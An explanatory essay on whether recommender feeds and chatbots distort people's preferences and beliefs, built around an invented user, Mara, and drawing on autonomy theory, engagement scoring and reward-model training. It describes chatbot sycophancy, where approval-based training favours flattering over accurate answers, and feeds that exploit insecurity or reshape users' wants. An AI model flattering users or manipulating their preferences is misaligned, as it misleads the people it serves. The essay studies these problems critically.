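# Preference authenticity and reality coherence: can AI-shaped information distort what people want and how they see the world?

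## What preferences, beliefs and AI-shaped information are

Preference authenticity is the degree to which a person's preferences are their own. Reality coherence is the degree to which people's beliefs are accurate, agree with one another, and include a correct view of what others believe. Philosophers and psychologists asked about both long before computers, usually with upbringing, advertising or propaganda in mind. The questions have returned because software now selects or writes much of what people read and watch. A recommender system chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the videos in a feed. A chatbot writes new text in response to each request. "AI-shaped information" covers the output of both.

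The worry is that AI-shaped information may leave people with preferences that are less their own, or with beliefs that are less accurate or less widely shared. Changing people's minds is not a fault in itself, since teachers and libraries do it all the time.

Suppose a user, Mara, joined a video app to watch cooking clips. Six months later she wants to follow a strict diet, and she believes that most people her age follow one. Is this want her own, and is her picture of the world worse than when she joined? The two questions can have different answers. Mara could be right about her peers and still have a want she would disown on reflection, or she could want the diet for her own reasons while being wrong about what other people eat.

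### Wanting and believing

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* separates beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If most people Mara's age eat normally, her belief about them is mistaken, and a decent survey would show that. If she is not yet on the diet, her desire is unsatisfied, but no survey could show it to be false. This is a large part of why authenticity is harder to study than accuracy.

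A preference is a disposition to rank or choose some things over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative. For example, a person may sincerely want to lose weight but want ice cream more.

Wants often rest on beliefs. Someone who thinks fluoride prevents cavities may prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may drop the preference on ceasing to think so. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this a simple form, in which the desirability of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. For Mara:

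desirability of the diet = P(health | diet) × value of dieting with health + P(no health | diet) × value of dieting without health

Suppose she values dieting with good health at 10 and dieting without it at −5. If she thinks the diet has a 30% chance of making her healthy, its desirability is −0.5. If several confident videos raise her estimate to 80%, its desirability is 7. She now wants the diet, though she cares about the same things as before. The values themselves, the 10 and the −5, could change instead. She might come to prize thinness for its own sake, and then correcting her beliefs about health would not stop her from wanting the diet.

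If changes in belief drove every change in preference, the question about Mara's want would reduce to the question about her beliefs. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for something close to this in 1977, holding that stable tastes, combined with changes in information, prices and income, could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. As a result, economists largely stopped discussing preference change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt this view. Models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong constraints, and people plainly seem to outgrow old pleasures and acquire new ones.

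Preferences also differ in how long they last. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort them into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Mara's craving for cake at eleven at night is a short-term want. Her plan to lose five kilos is a goal, her idea of herself as a disciplined person is part of her identity, and her concern for health is a value. These layers can conflict, so the question of what Mara wants may have no single answer on a given evening.

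A meta-preference is a preference about one's preferences. The standard example is a smoker who wishes they didn't want to smoke. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) also include preferences about how one's preferences form. For example, Mara might be glad that she wants the diet but object to having got that desire from a feed. They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. How much weight meta-preferences deserve depends on which account of authenticity one accepts.

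### Stated, revealed and constructed preferences

A stated preference is what people report when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from what they do. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from choices in 1938, to drop talk of mental states altogether. In the simplest form of this approach, if a person picks X when Y was also available, X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. Mara says she wants recipes but watches diet videos to the end, so her stated and revealed preferences differ.

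Asking people what they want and observing what they choose can both mislead. People misreport their wants, and the wording of a question can sway the answer. Choices depend on what is on offer, and in a feed the platform decides all the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The added option reversed the guest's ranking of the other two because the guest learned something about the friend from the offer.

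*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares asking people what they will like with inferring it from their past ratings. The film-rating site MovieLens had asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and in 551 cases the member later watched and rated the film. Members' guesses correlated 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on the same rating data. So people know things about their own tastes that the behavioural record lacks. But the trained recommenders did about as well as members at putting each member's films in the right order. The 551 cases may also be unrepresentative of the 26,020 guesses members made, because people tend to watch what they already expect to like. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, which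 partly explains why platforms prefer to infer preferences instead of asking.

Both methods assume that there is a preference there to find. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews two decades of experiments against that assumption. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, offering gamblers pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
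|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

The two bets, a safer one and a riskier one with a bigger prize, were each worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose each about equally often. Yet when the experimenters asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing draws attention to the odds of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize. On Slovic's reading, the gamblers formed their preferences when asked, rather than consulting a "master list" in their heads. A preference formed this way is called a constructed preference.

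The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study in 1979 to discredit the effect, but found it anyway. Later teams eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Construction therefore doesn't fully explain people's preferences, which seem to settle when people choose often and are penalized for mistakes. Slovic makes his claim about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

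A first strict diet is that sort of choice. If Mara had no view about diets when she joined, the app supplied much of the setting in which she formed a preference, rather than overwriting an older one. Few preferences are free of outside influence, so authenticity cannot simply mean the absence of such influence.

### How engineers train a feed

A feed starts with a record of behaviour. TikTok (2023) lists likes, shares, comments and follows among its signals, and treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest. A new user who picks no topics first gets popular videos, and the user's first reactions to those shape the next batch. Where a user's own record is incomplete, the system uses other people's behaviour. In TikTok's example, if Mara and another user have both engaged with the same two videos, and the other user has also engaged with a third, the system may predict that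 Mara will engage with the third too.

Engineers fit a model to this record so that it predicts what a user will do with an item. They call the measured behaviour engagement. When Mara opens the app, the software gathers candidate videos, predicts her reactions to each, turns the predictions into a score and shows her the top of the list. Her reactions then join the record. X (2026) describes the scoring step in the documentation for its published feed code. Its model predicts the probability of fifteen actions for every post, including liking, replying, lingering, blocking and reporting, and combines them:

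final score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. In a made-up example, a like counts 1, a finished video 2 and a tap on "Not Interested" −4. Mara has a 10% chance of liking a clip on knife skills, a 40% chance of finishing it and a 1% chance of rejecting it, so it scores 0.86. She has a 4% chance of liking a clip about a crash diet, a 60% chance of finishing it and a 5% chance of rejecting it. That clip scores 1.04 and ranks first, although Mara is less likely to like it and more likely to reject it.

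The choice of weights therefore matters a lot. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that around 2011–2012 YouTube changed its main targets from clicks to watch time and session length. There are good reasons to use behavioural signals, since they are plentiful, avoid the ambiguity of rating scales, and record what people do rather than what they claim. But *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that rapid clicks and views over-represent quick emotional reactions. In terms of the four layers, a system trained on them learns far more about Mara's cravings than about her values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which users weighted the values they wanted their feeds to express. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Meta also uses signals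 other than engagement, surveying people on whether a post was "worth your time" and using the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile.

Outsiders can test how closely a feed follows what a user watches. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran scripted TikTok accounts on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic. They then made copies with the same viewing history. Some copies skipped the topic for 200 videos, while others marked it "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared, and marking usually worked better, though the button is behind a long press or inside the share menu. When copies started watching the topic again, it often came to dominate the feed again, more so for cooking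 and fitness than for betting. Because scripts have no preferences, the audit measures only how the feed responds to behavior, not how it affects what people want. It suggests that Mara could not easily get rid of diet videos if she sometimes still watched one.

### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot's training begins with prediction too. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. They then train it partly on approval. Human raters read two answers to the same request and mark the one they think better. From many such marks the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

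P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Some also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and most train on other targets too, such as whether code runs.

Giving approval takes more thought than clicking. But raters judge an answer shortly after reading it, often without being able to check it, and an agreeable answer may please them more than a correct one. Sycophancy is the resulting tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If Mara asks whether her diet is a good idea, she might rate one reply highest tonight but wish in a year that she had received another. Whether training on approval or engagement can also reward a system for changing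 what people want depends on training details that this outline doesn't cover.

### Three parts of reality coherence

People in a group can be right about something, agree about it, or know what the others believe, without doing all three. Imagine a hundred people of Mara's age and a strict diet that does nothing for health. If all hundred think the diet works and each knows that the others think so too, they are still all wrong. If half think it works, half don't, and everyone knows about the split, they disagree, but nobody is mistaken about what the others believe. If all hundred privately think the diet is useless but each assumes the others believe in it, they are right about the diet and they agree, yet they may go on praising it to each other. Social psychologists call this last case pluralistic ignorance.

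So agreement is worth little without accuracy, and a survey covering only the diet would miss the problem in the last case.

Franklin and colleagues draw on a related distinction from behavioural science, between what most people do and what most people value. Mara's belief that most people her age follow a strict diet is about what they do. She may then assume that they approve of strict diets and would think less of her for eating cake, but that is a belief about what they value and needs separate evidence. Her feed is poor evidence for either belief because it shows videos she is likely to watch, not a random sample of her generation. If one in ten of her peers diets and six in ten of her clips show dieters, she will overestimate how many diet unless she corrects for the selection. Her neighbour, who sees different clips, may err in another direction, in which case the two will also disagree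 with each other.

Mistaken beliefs about other people can also create preferences. People imitate one another, so Mara may want the diet largely because she wrongly thinks everyone else is on it.

### Why the answer matters

Several institutions start from what people want. Economists often count people as better off when a market satisfies more of their preferences. Voting is commonly described as a way to combine citizens' preferences into a collective choice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should aim to realise human preferences. Kanwal and Tran observe that most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, treats those preferences as fixed targets.

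These practices have ways of dealing with ignorance and inconsistency. Some theories of welfare, for instance, count only the preferences a person would have after calm thought with full information. The practices are much less able to deal with cases where the party that satisfies a want also helped to create it. Suppose Mara buys a meal plan through the app. The sale counts as a gain for her, her purchase is added to the training data, and the next model predicts her wants better than the last. All of this would happen whether the app had discovered what she wanted or had caused her to want it.

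## When a preference counts as a person's own

Philosophers mostly discuss whether a want is a person's own under the heading of autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their wants, from autonomy, which concerns whether the wants that move them are independent and authentic. Mara bought the meal plan freely, since she could have closed the app without buying it, but that doesn't settle whether the want behind the purchase was her own.

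Autonomy can describe a whole person or a single want. An addicted smoker may lack autonomy in her want for cigarettes but govern the rest of her life well. The standard for autonomy can also be high or low. A plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, because moral responsibility, equal political standing and protection from paternalism all depend on it. Few people, if any, reach the ideal of being free from every distorting influence. Mara's want for a strict diet falls short of that ideal, but so does her earlier want for cooking clips, which she may have picked up from her mother or from television.

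### Endorsing one's own wants

The best-known account goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. It builds on meta-preferences, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. One kind is the "second-order volition", which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, explains that Frankfurt called a creature without any such volitions a "wanton", because it doesn't care which of its desires wins. Frankfurt's example is very young children. An unwilling addict does care, but according to Pomona College's teaching notes on the essay, he lacks free will because the desire that wins is not the one he wanted to win. Frankfurt (2005) later described the underlying capacity as people's ability to observe their own minds as if from a distance, and then approve of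 what they see or wish to be different.

Frankfurt offered this as a theory of free will, and later writers adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Gerald Dworkin wrote about autonomy directly. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and only when the process of identification meets procedural constraints. His wording, which Vice quotes and disputes in *Personal Autonomy* (1999), is that no influence may make this process "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin eventually dropped the requirement that people actually identify with their desires, and asked among other things that they be able to consider whether they do.

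Suppose Mara thinks about the diet and finds that she wants it to guide what she does. On Frankfurt's account the want is hers, even though it came from a feed. If she instead keeps starting crash diets but wishes the idea influenced her less, the want moves her against her will, much as an addiction would. If she has never considered the matter, it is unclear on Frankfurt's account whether the want is hers, but on Dworkin's later view it may be enough that she could consider it.

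Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent Mara any better than her craving for cake does. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one needs backing too, without end. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Frankfurt originally answered that a decisive identification with a desire "resounds" through all the levels. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher. In 1988 Frankfurt compared the matter to checking a sum. A person can always check again, but she has a reason to stop if she expects the results to agree. By 1992 he had moved to "satisfaction", a state in which a person has no tendency to change her condition.

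Satisfaction ends the regress because it isn't another attitude that needs approval. But this condition is easy to meet, and Peeters argues that it is too weak. Mara, scrolling contentedly at midnight, has no inclination to change anything, and a feed that never prompts her to doubt could keep her that way.

Endorsement may not be necessary either. People own many traits they don't approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes a similar point about weakness of will: if Mara eats the cake against her own judgement, she still authorises the act and has to answer for it. Endorsement can also be self-flattering. David Velleman, whose criticism Peeters takes up, thought that people who identify with some of their motives are apt to mistake an ideal self-image for themselves. Mara may endorse the diet because she likes to think of herself as disciplined.

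Everyday judgements about someone's "true self" partly reflect what the judge thinks is good, so they don't settle whether a preference is the person's own. The Experimental Philosophy Blog summarises research on cases in which a person rejects one of her desires. People thought the desire was no part of her true self when it was for something bad, but tended to count it as part of her true self when it was for something good. So a friend who says that the diet "isn't really Mara" may mostly mean that the diet is a bad idea.

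### Asking how the want arose

Manipulation can change what a person endorses as well as what she wants. Someone could brainwash her into approving of a motive, and on a strict endorsement account she would still be governing herself. In a well-known thought experiment by Alfred Mele, manipulators covertly turn a woman named Beth into the psychological twin of a colleague. Beth's wants now fit together just as her colleague's do, so examining their present minds can't show why only the colleague's wants seem to be her own. A similar problem could arise for Mara without brainwashing. The videos that made her want the diet may also have made her admire dieters, in which case asking whether she endorses the want would only reveal another attitude that came from the videos.

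*Disputing Autonomy* gives a useful map of the replies: *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's structural approach, which looks at how a person's attitudes fit together, with the procedural approach of Dworkin, Mele and John Christman, which adds conditions on how she came to have them. Christman set out his version in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Nobody is self-made, he observed, so an account of autonomy has to explain what makes values one's own even though they came from somewhere. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reproduces his conditions. Applied to Mara, they are:

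1. She did not resist the want while attending to how it developed, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Few people watch their wants develop, so applying the test usually means judging what they would have done if they had. If someone showed Mara the log, she would see that she finished one crash-diet clip because it was well edited, that the feed then offered four more, and that within two months dieters had replaced half of the recipes in her feed. She might not mind, since she took up running in much the same way. Or she might feel cheated and say she would have stopped it, in which case the want fails Christman's test, however warmly she endorsed it the day before.

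Christman revised the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which Quante (2012) quotes and criticises in *Autonomous by default*. The later version concerns a person's basic values and commitments, so it fits Mara's new concern with thinness better than a passing interest in a video. Under this version, the value is not hers if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting critically, in a variety of conditions and with an adequate description of how she came to hold it. Being alienated means that she would feel and judge that the value could not belong in an acceptable story of her life. The test does not require wholehearted approval, so it suits people with mixed feelings.

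Quante objects that Christman's test may require too little. If only deep alienation disqualifies a value, Mara could resent how the feed drew her in, wish she cared less about her weight, and still pass. But if any alienation disqualifies it, the test becomes as demanding as the one Christman wanted to replace. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a reason to doubt it. Anyone who claims that Mara's want is not her own would then have to point to a reason in her case, and a general suspicion of algorithms would not be enough.

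Much also depends on what counts as a factor that inhibits reflection. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and "unacceptable social conditioning" as obstructions that such theories try to exclude. But to apply that test, one must already know which conditioning is unacceptable, which is part of what the test is supposed to settle. One way to avoid this circularity is to check whether a person's thinking still responds to reasons. If Mara would drop the diet on hearing from her doctor that it was harming her, she still responds to reasons despite the feed, and an observer can establish that without first deciding whether the want is authentic. Responsiveness also faces a counterexample in Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes her unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that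 even if jealousy made him incapable of seeing the truth, he would still be the author of what he did.

A more radical objection is that every want has outside causes. Incompatibilists hold that people cannot govern themselves if earlier events beyond their control determine their motives. On their view, brainwashing is just a vivid example of what would be true of all motives in a deterministic world, where Mara's love of cooking would be no more her own than her diet. The usual reply is that autonomy requires enough distance from one's values to assess them critically, alone or in conversation with others, but does not require being their ultimate source. Followers of Kant add that a person making up her mind still has to decide what the facts give her reason to do, whatever caused her to be the way she is. If these replies succeed, an objection to a feed has to concern how it caused a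 want, not merely that it did.

### Narrow options and other people

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable as his model of adaptive preferences, wants that adjust to what is available without the person choosing or noticing the change. A feed could produce them by leaving things out. If recipes disappear from Mara's screen and she comes to think they were dull anyway, her preference has changed without anyone giving her a reason to like them less.

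But adjusting to limits is often sensible. An injured runner who comes to love swimming has adapted to her options, and few people would call her new love fake. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who argue that gendered and racial power shapes what people want from work, care and risk, so preferences under structural inequality shouldn't be taken at face value. Yet discounting what disadvantaged people want gives others an excuse to overrule them. Quante likewise argues that too demanding a standard of autonomy ends up justifying paternalism. Restoring the missing options avoids some of this danger. The platform could put recipes back in Mara's feed without deciding for her that she likes them.

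Relational accounts start from the fact that people become self-governing with the help of others. Baumann (2008) distinguishes two kinds in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*. Causally relational accounts hold that certain relationships help people develop and exercise autonomy, while constitutively relational accounts hold that a person's social standing or environment is part of autonomy itself. Several relational philosophers stress self-respect and self-trust, because someone who doesn't trust her own judgement can't form a point of view of her own. Suppose that hundreds of before-and-after videos have taught Mara to distrust both her hunger and her judgement about it. She might then endorse the diet, approve of how she came to it and still lack autonomy, because she no longer gives her own doubts any weight.

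Some constitutive accounts also require that a person be free of other people's constraint when she forms her plans. Critics object that this assumes a particular view of how to live. By this standard, a woman who freely and rationally enters a convent and promises obedience would not count as autonomous, and the concept would apply only to lives the theorist approves of. Defenders answer with a "weakly substantive" view, which includes only values that reasonable people with different outlooks could accept. Self-trust seems a good candidate, since a nun needs it as much as an entrepreneur does.

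### If preferences are constructed

All these accounts seem to presuppose that there was already something in Mara for the feed to distort. A sceptic can argue that often there is nothing, because people frequently form a preference only when a question or a choice prompts one, as Slovic's gamblers did when they priced their bets. Mara had no settled view on strict diets when she joined the app. Any setting in which she formed one would have shaped it, whether that was the feed, a doctor's office or a dinner with friends. On this argument, calling the dinner's result authentic and the feed's result distorted only expresses a preference for one setting over the other.

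The sceptic is right that there was no original preference to preserve, but that doesn't make every way of constructing one equally good. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about its survival rate than when they read about its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. There is more reason to think a preference reflects what the person cares about if it stays the same under both descriptions. Kanwal and Tran propose broader standards for changes in people's values. The changes should stay coherent, be endorsed on reflection, rest on sound beliefs, avoid manipulation and leave people with more power to act when they are uncertain. The standards of endorsement and manipulation raise the problems already described. The standard of sound belief doesn't, because if Mara wants the diet only because of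 invented health statistics, something went wrong whether or not she has a true self.

Facts about a person also constrain how their preferences are constructed. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She comes to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law, so the question helped to construct the desire. But Brown points out that constructing desires that will make a person happy takes self-knowledge, such as knowing which surroundings suit their personality and whose company they enjoy. If Mara feels faint when she skips a meal and loves cooking for friends, a strict diet suits her badly, even though she never had a preference about diets.

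A drawback of this reply is that if authenticity depends on the quality of a process, there may be no single preference that Mara would have had without interference. Two good processes could have led her to different wants, each of them her own.

Some changes also alter the person who has to judge them. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience concerns events, such as becoming a parent, that people cannot fully imagine beforehand and that may change what they care about. In January, before she had the experience, Mara would have found counting calories joyless. By July she can't imagine living without it, but she is judging it by values that the experience gave her. Her later approval is weak evidence for another reason. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Richard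 Pettigrew, who disagrees with Paul about how to make such decisions, thinks it is rational to learn from similar people who have already been through the change. Mara could find out how former dieters her age feel about it three years later, though the experience may also have shaped their feelings.

### Influence people welcome

Much deliberate influence on what people want looks harmless or admirable. Aristotle thought that moral education should train desire through habit. Schools still try to make children care about fairness and tolerance, and health services try to make smokers want cigarettes less. In Brown's example, a mother asks her brash son, who plans to become an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. She may well change his ambition, and he will understand it better whether or not he keeps it.

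Therapy has some obvious safeguards, since the client usually asks for it, knows roughly what change she wants and can stop going. Teaching is harder to defend this way, because children rarely ask for it and often resist. A girl might hate her piano lessons at eight and love music at thirty. Christman's 1991 conditions count against her love of music being her own, since she resisted it while it developed. His later version handles the case better, because it makes the answer depend on whether the adult, looking back with a fair description of those lessons, would feel alienated from that love.

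Gratitude can't be the whole test, because indoctrinated people are often grateful for their indoctrination. In accounts based on reasoning, the most important difference between indoctrination and teaching is whether the pupil can still question her attitudes. Indoctrination removes that ability, while a good teacher strengthens it, even though the pupil may use it to reject the teacher's beliefs.

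Software can help people form preferences that count as their own. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions social "scaffolding", which includes technology that enables people to live autonomously. Mara might ask a chatbot to help her give up smoking, or to make the best case against her diet. In both cases she sets the aim and can judge the result. Her feed is different because she joined it for cooking clips. Agreeing to receive recommendations did not mean agreeing to a new attitude towards her body, though she might have agreed to that too if asked.

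### Two accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. As Brown reports their view, manipulators exploit people's vulnerabilities to steer their behaviour towards the manipulators' own ends. Susser and his colleagues give the example of a leaked Facebook strategy document, which described using young people's posts and pictures to work out when they felt stressed, defeated or useless. An advertiser with that information could reach them when they were most insecure. The three object that such influence thwarts people's capacity to make decisions "they can recognize and endorse as their own".

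Another group of views focuses on what happens in the person's mind. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, "bypassing" views hold that manipulated people acquire attitudes in a way that goes around their capacities for control over their mental lives. An influence could do this even if it were in plain sight or had no manipulator behind it.

The accounts differ over Mara. Suppose the app labels each diet clip "You are seeing this because insecure people watch it for longer." The influence is no longer hidden, so it is hard to call manipulation on the hidden-influence account. If the clip works on her insecurity exactly as before, a bypassing view still gives grounds to object. Now suppose a clip argues carefully from a fabricated study, and Mara weighs the argument and accepts it. The hidden-influence account easily explains what is wrong with this clip,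 but the bypassing view needs a further clause about deception, because the clip persuaded Mara through her own reasoning.

The two views also differ over intention. Nobody at the platform has to care whether Mara diets. The engineers set a target such as viewing time, and diet clips happened to help meet it. A defender of the hidden-influence account can say that the company wants her attention and exploits her insecurity through the feed to get it. But her new desire is then a by-product, and it is less clear that anyone manipulated her into having it. A bypassing view avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Its defenders have to show that watching hundreds of similar clips bypasses a person's control, even though she could have thought about any of them.

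### Brown's argument about recommender systems

Brown argues that recommender systems both help and hinder people's capacity to be their authentic selves. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions, so someone can be more authentic in one respect and less in another. He concentrates on two dimensions, "volitional alignment" and "self-understanding". Volitional alignment, an idea from Frankfurt, means acting on desires one reflectively endorses. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form good ones.

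Brown's criticism concerns alignment. Feeds rely on behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from very different states of mind. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, find this one eye-catching but a waste of time, be watching it out of hatred, or have looked up because her spouse was talking. A system that records only the pause can't distinguish these cases. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's argument in the 1970s that observers cannot infer a person's preferences from choices alone, Brown concludes that current recommenders "foster volitional misalignment by design". He also cites an experiment in which most participants set limits on their own screen time and kept them, which suggests that they used their phones more than they wanted to.

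The premise is sound, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. A system that cannot detect Mara's reflective desires will sometimes satisfy them by accident. Showing that it makes her less aligned would require a comparison with what she would have done that evening otherwise, perhaps watching television programmed with even less information about her. The screen-time result shows a problem of self-control, but it doesn't separate the effect of the feed's ranking from everything else that makes a phone tempting. Platforms also don't rely on engagement alone. Brown himself reproduces a simplified scoring formula that subtracts points for probable clickbait and low-quality news, and Meta uses its "worth your time" surveys to try to learn what people think on reflection.

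A deeper problem is that alignment can improve for the wrong reason. When Mara first watched diet clips, she may have wished she didn't. If the feed later leads her to admire dieters, she will endorse the desire it gave her, and her wants will align again. Measured by alignment alone, she has become more authentic. Brown's first dimension can therefore identify a feed that frustrates people's reflective desires, but not one that changes those desires to fit. Identifying that kind of feed requires something like Christman's attention to a desire's history.

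Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties whose long marriage to a woman has pushed his bisexuality into the background. Hao notices that his feed contains a lot of LGBTQ+ content, concludes that he behaves like a member of that community, and decides to explore this side of himself. The BBC journalist Ellie House had a similar experience after Netflix recommended series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Casey Doyle has objected to this use of algorithms because they generalise from groups of similar people, and because a person who defers to them about her own mind stops making it up for herself. Brown answers that Hao and House took the recommendations as a prompt for questions that only they could answer, rather than deferring to them.

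That answer works as long as the prompt carries information. Brown's next example shows how it can fail. Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees content aimed at conservative Muslim women and infers that she behaves like a conservative. Alarmed, she sees less of her family. But the system may have chosen the content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Hao could be making the same mistake, and neither of them can check. The evidence for feeds improving self-knowledge consists of one invented case and one journalist's account. The same mechanism would produce false insights as readily as true ones. Mara, for example, might conclude from her feed that she is "someone who struggles with food" when she had only watched a well-edited clip to the end.

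Brown proposes giving users control and explanations. Platforms could ask people what they want to see, let them choose between ranking systems, or let them instruct a recommender in conversation. He accepts that many users ignore the controls they already have, much as MovieLens members ignored nearly all requests for their predictions, but he thinks people might use better tools. He also sees a conflict between his two dimensions. If House had specified all her playlists in advance, she would probably never have come across the one that made her wonder. As a compromise, he suggests that the system tell users what resemblance it has found and ask whether they would like more of the same.

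Explanations would help with Farah's problem if they make clear what "users like you" means. They would also give Mara the history that Christman's test requires, since she can hardly say whether she accepts how a want arose without knowing how it did. Brown concedes that engineers still can't explain the most sophisticated recommenders. Until they can, Mara can only judge her own guess about how her want arose.

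## How a distorted preference could be detected

Mara's platform logs everything she watches, skips and buys. Between January and July, she switches from watching recipes to watching diet clips, and then she buys a meal plan. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether what she cares about has changed or only what she believes.

### Taste or belief

Suppose that the value Mara puts on a meal plan is a simple product:

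value = taste × believed quality

Taste is how much she cares about what the plan promises. Believed quality is how well she thinks it delivers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). In January the plan is worth 1 to her. By July it is worth 2, and she pays a price she would have refused before. Two different histories fit this rise:

| | Taste | Believed quality | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
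| July, if her taste changed | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| July, if her belief changed | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In either case she would pay up to the same price and reject the same alternatives. Observing more purchases of the same plan wouldn't help distinguish the two cases, because each purchase depends only on the product of her taste and her belief. Many pairs give the same product, including a taste of 2.5 and a belief of 0.8.

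A second measurement can show which of the two histories occurred. The simplest is to ask Mara how well she thinks the plan works. If she says 0.5, her taste must have risen to 4. An experimenter could also show her good evidence that the plan's quality is 0.5 and then see what she would pay. The value will stay at 2 if her taste changed and fall back to 1 if her belief changed.

Both methods can go wrong. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking about preferences helps form them, and asking Mara how confident she is might likewise make her less confident. Evidence works only to the extent that she trusts it. Suppose her belief had risen to 1 and the evidence lowers it only to 0.75. The plan is then worth 1.5 to her, and an experimenter who assumes she fully accepted the evidence will wrongly conclude that her taste rose to 3.

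An observer can also check a user's beliefs against the world. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs and preferences as separate hidden states, and propose that a system should not increase the expected error in the beliefs that preferences depend on. For forecasts, they suggest measuring error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If Mara gave the diet an 80% chance of improving her health and it didn't, her error is 0.64, whereas a forecast of 30% would have given an error of 0.09. One forecast proves little, but if thousands of users became worse forecasters after joining, that would be evidence against the feed, whatever their true tastes are.

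Choices also depend on how well people act on their preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from behaviour without making normative assumptions. When Mara finishes a diet clip at midnight, she may prefer it to sleep, or she may prefer sleep and fail to put the phone down. To decide between these readings, the observer has to assume something about which of her choices are mistakes.

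*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a similar problem for engineers. A recommender's predictions can improve because it has learned about its users or because it has changed their preferences.

### Comparison with a baseline

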